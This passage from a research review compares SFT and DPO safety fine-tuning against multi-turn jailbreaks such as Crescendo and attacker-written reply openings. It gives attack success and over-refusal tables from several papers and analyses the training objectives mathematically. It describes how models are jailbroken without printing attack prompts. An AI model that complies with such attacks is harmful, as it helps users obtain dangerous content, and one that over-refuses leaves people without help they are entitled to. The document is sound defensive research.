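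This affects their summary measure of helpfulness, which averages the MT-Bench score, multiplied by ten, and the share of XSTest prompts answered. One MT-Bench point therefore counts as much as ten percentage points of XSTest refusals. On Qwen, SFT raises this measure from 76.8 to 78.9 even though XSTest refusals more than double, so a reader who sees only the combined score would miss the increase in over-refusal.

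The MT-Bench results in *MUSE* are less reassuring than its exam scores. On Llama-3-8B, the score fell from 7.14 to 6.96 with DPO and to 6.71 with MUSE-D. MUSE-D also scored lowest of the three versions on the other two models, though only by 0.04 to 0.16 points. In its results section, *MUSE* claims "no statistically significant decline" but reports no test. The drop was largest on Llama-3-8B, the model that supplied the training pairs and the one on which MUSE-D was most effective against attacks.

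One possible reason is that MUSE-D's training includes harmless turns that the search rated as risky. If the model learns to be more guarded mid-conversation, some ordinary multi-turn answers could get worse. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect. In Ma and colleagues' version, MUSE-D scored 6.27 on Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as the untrained model.

*MTSA* reports almost no loss in conversation quality. It also gives AlpacaEval scores for MTSA and the two rival red-teaming methods, HARM and MART.

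| Model | Training, after three rounds | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | None | 6.76 | 78.35 |
| | HARM | 6.35 | 73.92 |
| | MART | 6.46 | 74.81 |
| | MTSA | 6.78 | 77.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 5.64 | 71.39 |
| | HARM | 5.18 | 64.13 |
| | MART | 5.31 | 66.15 |
| | MTSA | 5.57 | 70.21 |

MTSA preserved answer quality better than HARM and MART, dropping about 1 point on AlpacaEval while they dropped 3.5 to 7.3. The comparison doesn't show whether MTSA's loss function, harmless prompts or helpfulness reward explains the smaller drop. In the same table, HARM and MART reduced XSTest refusals, so a model can refuse fewer harmless prompts and still give worse answers.

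### How benign dialogues and the reference model limit the damage

In SFT, benign dialogues train the model to keep answering. Ma and colleagues used replies that the original model had written itself, and in that case the benign loss has a simple interpretation. Write $\pi_0$ for the original model. If the replies are ordinary samples from it, the average loss on a benign history $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid h)\right] = H\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid h)\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\right).$$

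The first term, the entropy of the original model's replies, doesn't depend on the model being trained. The second term is zero at the start and grows as the trained model moves away from the original. Benign dialogues therefore have no effect on average until the refusal examples start to change how the model treats harmless requests, after which they pull the model back toward its original behavior.

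DPO similarly penalizes drift from its reference model, but only on the conversation histories in the training data. If those are all attacks, no term in the loss directly preserves the model's answers to harmless questions. Adding preference pairs that rank a helpful answer to such a question above a refusal would do this.

In *TRACE*, SFT without benign examples or a reference-model penalty lost less than 2 points on MMLU, which suggests that these restraints don't explain the stable exam scores. Small learning rates and small datasets may be enough to preserve exam performance.

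TRACE limits the damage by penalizing the size of the safety loss's gradient. For a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$, the weights move by $\eta\lVert g\rVert$. If the model's output on some harmless input changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the weights, one step can change that output by at most $K\eta\lVert g\rVert$. Smaller gradients therefore limit the change on all inputs, including ones the developer did not think to collect. But the bound is loose where $K$ is large, and even a small change may make the model refuse a harmless request that it was already close to refusing.

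Li and colleagues tested the penalty on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried replacing it with 400 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| Version of TRACE | Mean multi-turn ASR | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With gradient penalty | 27.1 | 66.71 | 78.27 |
| With benign examples instead | 36.5 | 66.08 | 77.15 |
| With neither | 20.9 | 65.42 | 75.36 |

The gradient penalty and the benign examples both preserved some capability but made the model easier to attack. The gradient penalty did better on all three measures, though using more benign data or weighting it differently might change that result.

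More benign data doesn't seem to solve over-refusal either. When Ma and colleagues varied the data mixture for their reinforcement learning method on Llama, extra attack dialogues improved resistance to human-written attacks but sharply increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality. Extra benign dialogues reduced over-refusal only marginally. This may be because most of the benign chats are far from anything the model might refuse, so adding more teaches it little about difficult cases.

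Harmless turns from attack dialogues should teach the model more, and they could also test for over-refusal. A developer could stop each held-out attack dialogue just before the first harmful request and check whether the trained model still answers the last harmless question.

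## Why the better objective differs between models

In Ma and colleagues' comparison, SFT improved Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by similar amounts, while DPO helped Qwen far more than Llama. To explain why the better objective differs, we therefore need to explain why DPO's effect varies between models, and a weakness that DPO has in every model wouldn't explain that. Almost all the evidence comes from models trained and tested on single requests, so it may not carry over to conversations.

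### The safe reply can lose probability too

The DPO loss can fall even when the safe reply becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The table shows an invented example at $h_4$, with $\beta = 0.5$ and each reply treated as a single choice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of the safe reply $a_4^+$ | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the harmful reply $a_4^-$ | 0.60 | 0.01 |
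| Probability of all other replies | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.168 |
| SFT loss | 1.20 | 1.90 |

Training improved the DPO loss but worsened the SFT loss. Whether it made the model safer depends on the replies outside the preference pair. The probability of a harmful answer fell from 60% to 1% if those replies are reworded refusals, but rose from 70% to 85% if they are reworded harmful answers.

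This couldn't happen if every reply had its own independent logit (the score that a model converts into a probability). A DPO step would raise the safe reply's logit and lower the harmful one's, so the safe reply would always gain. In a real model, all replies depend on the same weights, and the step also moves the logits of replies outside the pair. For a small step that changes each logit $s$ by $\Delta s$,

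$$\Delta \log \pi(a^+ \mid h) \approx \Delta s(a^+) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\Delta s(a).$$

The safe reply loses probability whenever its logit rises by less than the average.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO's gradient also shrinks too early. In the table's example, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in that gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.15, even though the safe reply has lost half its probability. Under SFT, the gradient on the safe reply's logit would have magnitude $1 - \pi(a^+ \mid h)$, which rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

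Their remedy, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), gives each reply its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi(a^+ \mid h, a^-_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta\,\ell(a^-)\right).$$

The first term applies SFT to a refusal that follows the opening tokens of a harmful reply, $a^-_{<k}$, which trains the model to stop partway. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful reply relative to the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to refusal tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns higher probability.

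Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 single harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions, with the same learning rate for every method. They did find displacement, in that after a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave the safe replies in the training data a lower probability than the original model did. The table shows ASR in percent on two of their tests. In the first, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. The second replays Crescendo conversations.

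| Model | Training | Harmful opening | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 54.7 | 52.1 |
| | SFT | 7.1 | 51.1 |
| | DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 |
| | DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 34.6 | 55.4 |
| | SFT | 1.0 | 50.5 |
| | DPO | 6.0 | 44.6 |
| | DOOR | 0.9 | 52.5 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 34.7 |

SFT clearly beats DPO when the attacker supplies the opening, as the displacement account predicts, but the multi-turn results don't show the same pattern. The percentages are consistent with 94 test conversations for Llama and 101 for Gemma, which would put SFT ahead by one conversation on Llama and DPO ahead by six on Gemma. The test is also noisy, since the original models failed in only about half of the conversations, even though the researchers had selected those conversations because the attack worked.

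Displacement also explains the reversal poorly. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen much harder with DPO than Llama, yet DPO was the better objective on Qwen and the worse one on Llama. Harder training should allow more displacement, so if displacement were the cause, we would expect the opposite result.

A developer could test whether displacement held DPO back on Llama by recording the probability of the chosen reply $a_4^+$ throughout DPO on both models, then sampling the replies that gained probability and judging them for harm. They could then add an SFT loss on the chosen reply to DPO. If displacement was the cause, the added loss should close most of the gap between DPO and SFT on Llama and make little difference on Qwen.

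### Who wrote the two replies

The replies in a pair can differ in style as well as safety. If a stronger model writes every chosen reply and the model being trained writes every rejected one, it can lower the loss just by imitating the stronger model's style.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, then ran DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only how they built the pairs. The table shows three of their seven methods. In the last two, a reward model picks the best and worst replies from a pool. ASR is the percentage of 100 harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded, each sent in a single turn with no jailbreak tactic.

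| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own reply rejected | Pool from 11 models | Pool from the model itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 29 |

Self-written pairs gave the lowest ASR on every model, 29 to 49 points below the GPT-4o pairs, but the two methods differ in more than who wrote the pairs. The GPT-4o method always treats the model's own reply as the rejected one, even when it is a good refusal. The 11-model pool is a fairer comparison because, like the self-written pairs, it uses the reward model. Self-written pairs beat the pool by only 2 to 15 points, and on three of the six models the gap is 3 points or less, which could be chance.

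The ranking of the two pools depends on the metric too. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder ASR based on stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the 11-model pool matches or beats self-written pairs on all six models. The measure is probably less reliable, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase.

The training curves support the idea of a shortcut. With GPT-4o's replies as the chosen side, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell nearly all chosen replies from rejected ones. The cue remains unknown. Pairs with human-chosen replies had the same problem. For those pairs, the attack success rate was 51% originally, 49% after the researchers matched reply lengths, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

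Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They paired safe replies from Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Small with the target model's own unsafe replies, which is close to the arrangement that did worst in *More is Less*. With 2,000 pairs, DPO lowered the ASR of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models by 10 to 30% on topics and attack styles absent from training. One likely reason for the better result is that they used only the target's unsafe replies as rejected ones, so every pair contrasted a safe reply with an unsafe one. These attacks were also single-turn.

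Which model wrote the training text could explain a difference between models, because the same text is closer to one model's own writing than to another's. *MUSE*'s transferred pairs fit this explanation, since they worked best on the model that produced them. But it would explain the reversal only if Ma and colleagues' DPO pairs resemble Qwen3-8B's writing more than Llama-3.1-8B's, which nobody seems to have measured.

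An experiment could settle whether the difference depends on which model wrote the preference pairs. Llama, Qwen and an outside model would each write chosen and rejected replies to the same attack histories, and a judge would confirm the labels. SFT would train on the same chosen replies as DPO. If authorship is the cause, DPO should do better on Llama when Llama wrote the pairs, and it should lose much of its lead over SFT on Qwen when another model wrote them.

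### When one side of the pair is easier to learn

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, a different group from the one behind DOOR, argue that models overfit whichever reply they understand better. They measure understanding by what they call mutual information:

$$I(h,a) = H(a) - H(a \mid h).$$

Here $H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token across the reply, computed first without the request and then with it. The measure is high when the request makes the model much more certain. It is a rough measure, because a model can be certain of the next token and still be wrong.

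In a set of 20,000 single-turn pairs, the two replies in a pair often scored quite differently. The safe reply tended to score higher for harmful requests, and the rejected reply tended to score higher for harmless ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues split the pairs at the median gap and trained on each half. Training on the unbalanced half, where the gaps were larger, produced larger reward margins but a less safe model, much as Wang and colleagues' easily separated pairs did. The effect was small. On Mistral-7B, the balanced half did better by 1.28 percentage points on StrongREJECT and by 4 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest. These figures are consistent with test sets of 313 and 200 prompts, so the gains would be four and eight prompts.

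Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by

$$\lambda^+ = \frac{2\,I(h,a^-)^{\alpha}}{I(h,a^+)^{\alpha} + I(h,a^-)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2\,I(h,a^+)^{\alpha}}{I(h,a^+)^{\alpha} + I(h,a^-)^{\alpha}},$$

with $\alpha = 1.5$. If the safe reply's value is twice the harmful reply's, the weights are 0.52 for the safe reply and 1.48 for the harmful one.

On a typical harmful request, B-DPO pulls the safe reply up less than DPO does and pushes the harmful reply down more. DOOR does nearly the reverse, because it was designed to fix DPO's weak pull on the safe reply. Both papers report better safety than DPO. These results don't contradict each other, since the papers used different models and attacks, but they make it hard to believe that either paper has found DPO's main fault.

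B-DPO's ablation also leaves the cause unclear. On Qwen2-7B, the share of safe replies on StrongREJECT was 84.0% with DPO and 92.0% with B-DPO. B-DPO's two unequal weights alone gave 85.3%, and adding a factor that keeps the overall gradient at its usual size raised the share to 92.0%. The factor alone gave 86.6%. By the printed formula, the factor equals 1 when the two weights are equal, so that run should have been plain DPO. Either the researchers kept the unequal weights inside the factor, or two runs of DPO differed by 2.6 points by chance.

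The study has no SFT baseline and doesn't include Llama. But computing the values for 20,000 pairs took only 0.4 hours on one GPU, so a developer could test the idea without any training by computing them for a shared set of attack dialogues on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. If the gaps are no larger on Llama than on Qwen, the explanation is wrong. If they are larger, DPO on the balanced half should give more similar results on the two models.

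### How hard each method trained

SFT and DPO might also have the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but end up at different points on it. Stronger training would make a model look safer and refuse more harmless requests, and the "better objective" would be the one with the better-chosen learning rate, $\beta$ and number of steps.

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) has the closest thing to a matched comparison. It studies how models handle single harmful requests with distorted spelling, and an appendix compares SFT and DPO at the same dataset size and share of harmless examples. The figures are percentages.

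| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, DPO | ASR, SFT | XSTest refusals, untrained | XSTest refusals, DPO | XSTest refusals, SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |

The appendix states that SFT has the lower ASR on all four models, but in its reported numbers DPO does better on Mistral. On Llama, SFT's much lower ASR overstates its advantage, because the SFT-trained model refuses two thirds of harmless prompts.

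Despite the equal size, SFT and DPO training differed. The learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT ($2 \times 10^{-5}$) than for DPO ($5 \times 10^{-7}$), and each run stopped when its own validation results stopped improving. Li, Wu and Liu also tried other learning rates on Llama, with overlapping ranges for the two methods. SFT's ASR stayed between 2.5 and 7.0% and DPO's between 34.0 and 44.5%, so the learning rate alone doesn't explain the gap. But the same rate may change the two models by different amounts, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows.

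With 200 examples instead of 1,000, SFT on Llama had an ASR of 29.5% and refused 8.4% of XSTest prompts, close to DPO's 35.5% and 7.2%. On Llama, the two methods could well have the same tradeoff between attack success and refusing harmless prompts, with the larger SFT run much further along it. That can't be the case on Mistral, where SFT refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as DPO without being any safer.

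Ma and colleagues' multi-turn results show a similar split between models. On Llama, SFT was safer than DPO but also refused more, as we would expect if it had trained the model harder along the same tradeoff between safety and refusals. On Qwen, DPO was safer than SFT with nearly equal refusals on XSB, and training strength can't explain that result, although DPO did refuse more than SFT on XSTest.

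Li, Wu and Liu say their comparison is a probe of whether training can repair refusals selectively, not a benchmark of defences. They tested only small adapters with a fixed recipe, so DPO's failure there doesn't mean that DPO can't work. Their three judges differed by up to 18 points on the same model's ASR, and they advise against interpreting differences below 10 points. Only the gap on Llama is larger than that.

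They ran DPO on Mistral four times with the same settings but different random seeds, and got ASRs of 20, 22, 25 and 37%. Comparisons based on single runs, like Ma and colleagues', may therefore be unreliable.

A developer could test this explanation by training each method at several strengths on both models, with a few seeds each, and comparing safe rates at equal over-refusal. The most useful single run would be DPO on Llama with the settings that Ma and colleagues used on Qwen. If DPO matched SFT there, much of the reversal would disappear. This run should come before more elaborate experiments, because the known difference in tuning is the simplest explanation for DPO's poor result on Llama.

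### Starting with few refusals

The last possible explanation concerns SFT and is only a hypothesis. If SFT trains a model on its own refusals, a model that rarely refuses may supply too few of them, or only refusals of blunt requests, and so learn less from the training. Untrained Qwen3-8B was less safe than untrained Llama-3.1-8B, and SFT removed about 26% of Qwen's failures, compared with 40% of Llama's.

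Two of Ma and colleagues' other results count against it. Inserting a decision to refuse was enough to make untrained models answer safely, so a lack of refusals doesn't seem to be the problem. SFT also taught Qwen to refuse, but often in the wrong places.

Swapping the targets would show whether Qwen's own refusals limit SFT's effect on it. Qwen would train on Llama's refusals and Llama on Qwen's, with the same histories and number of examples. If SFT's effect on Qwen hardly changes, Qwen's own refusals weren't the limit.

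### SFT first, then DPO

Developers can use both methods, and running SFT before DPO makes sense because DPO only rewards change relative to the reference model. Suppose the harmful reply starts out 90 times as likely as the safe one, and DPO achieves a log-ratio gap of 4. That shifts the odds toward the safe reply by a factor of about 55, but the harmful reply is still 1.6 times as likely. If SFT first makes the two equally likely, the same gap leaves the safe reply about 55 times as likely as the harmful one.

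SFT changes what the model writes, so the developer should sample new preference pairs after SFT to keep the data on-policy.

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model to reason about a request before answering. They then sample several replies from it and have a judge score the reasoning and the answer separately for harm. They apply the DPO loss to each part, weighted by how much that part's score differs between the two replies in a pair. If the scores differ by 1 point for the reasoning and 3 for the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. They treat the parts separately because about 15% of the SFT model's failures combined sound reasoning with a harmful answer, or the reverse.

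The formula can produce a negative weight when the chosen reply has the better answer but the worse reasoning. If its answer is better by 3 points and its reasoning is worse by 1, the weights become 1.5 and −0.5. The negative weight correctly favours the other reply's reasoning, but it also rewards the model for increasing that part of the DPO loss without limit.

The results for Llama-2-7B include ordinary DPO as a baseline. ASR is in percent on three kinds of single request.

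| Training | Unmodified | Changed writing style | Persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 78.2 | 65.1 | 18.7 |
| Safety SFT | 43.9 | 31.9 | 9.7 |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | 14.1 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

If the DPO baseline started from the model in the row above it, as Alignment-Weighted DPO does, the second stage roughly halved ASR on the first two kinds of request and cut it by 80% on the third. That would be a good reason to run both stages, though part of the gain could come from the extra training alone. Adding reasoning to the SFT data lowered ASR on unmodified requests even more, from 43.9% to 14.1%, without changing the objective.

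Running SFT before DPO doesn't guarantee a good result. All of Wang and colleagues' models went through SFT first, and Qwen2.5-7B still complied with 66% of plain harmful requests after DPO on the GPT-4o pairs. The paper doesn't report ASR after SFT alone, so DPO may have helped a little, done nothing or made the model worse.

DPO may have done poorly on Llama because Llama initially assigned too little probability to the safe replies. To test this for multi-turn jailbreaks, researchers could train Llama and Qwen on the same attack dialogues with SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO on newly sampled pairs, using equal computation for each. If the explanation is right, adding SFT before DPO should improve results much more on Llama than on Qwen.
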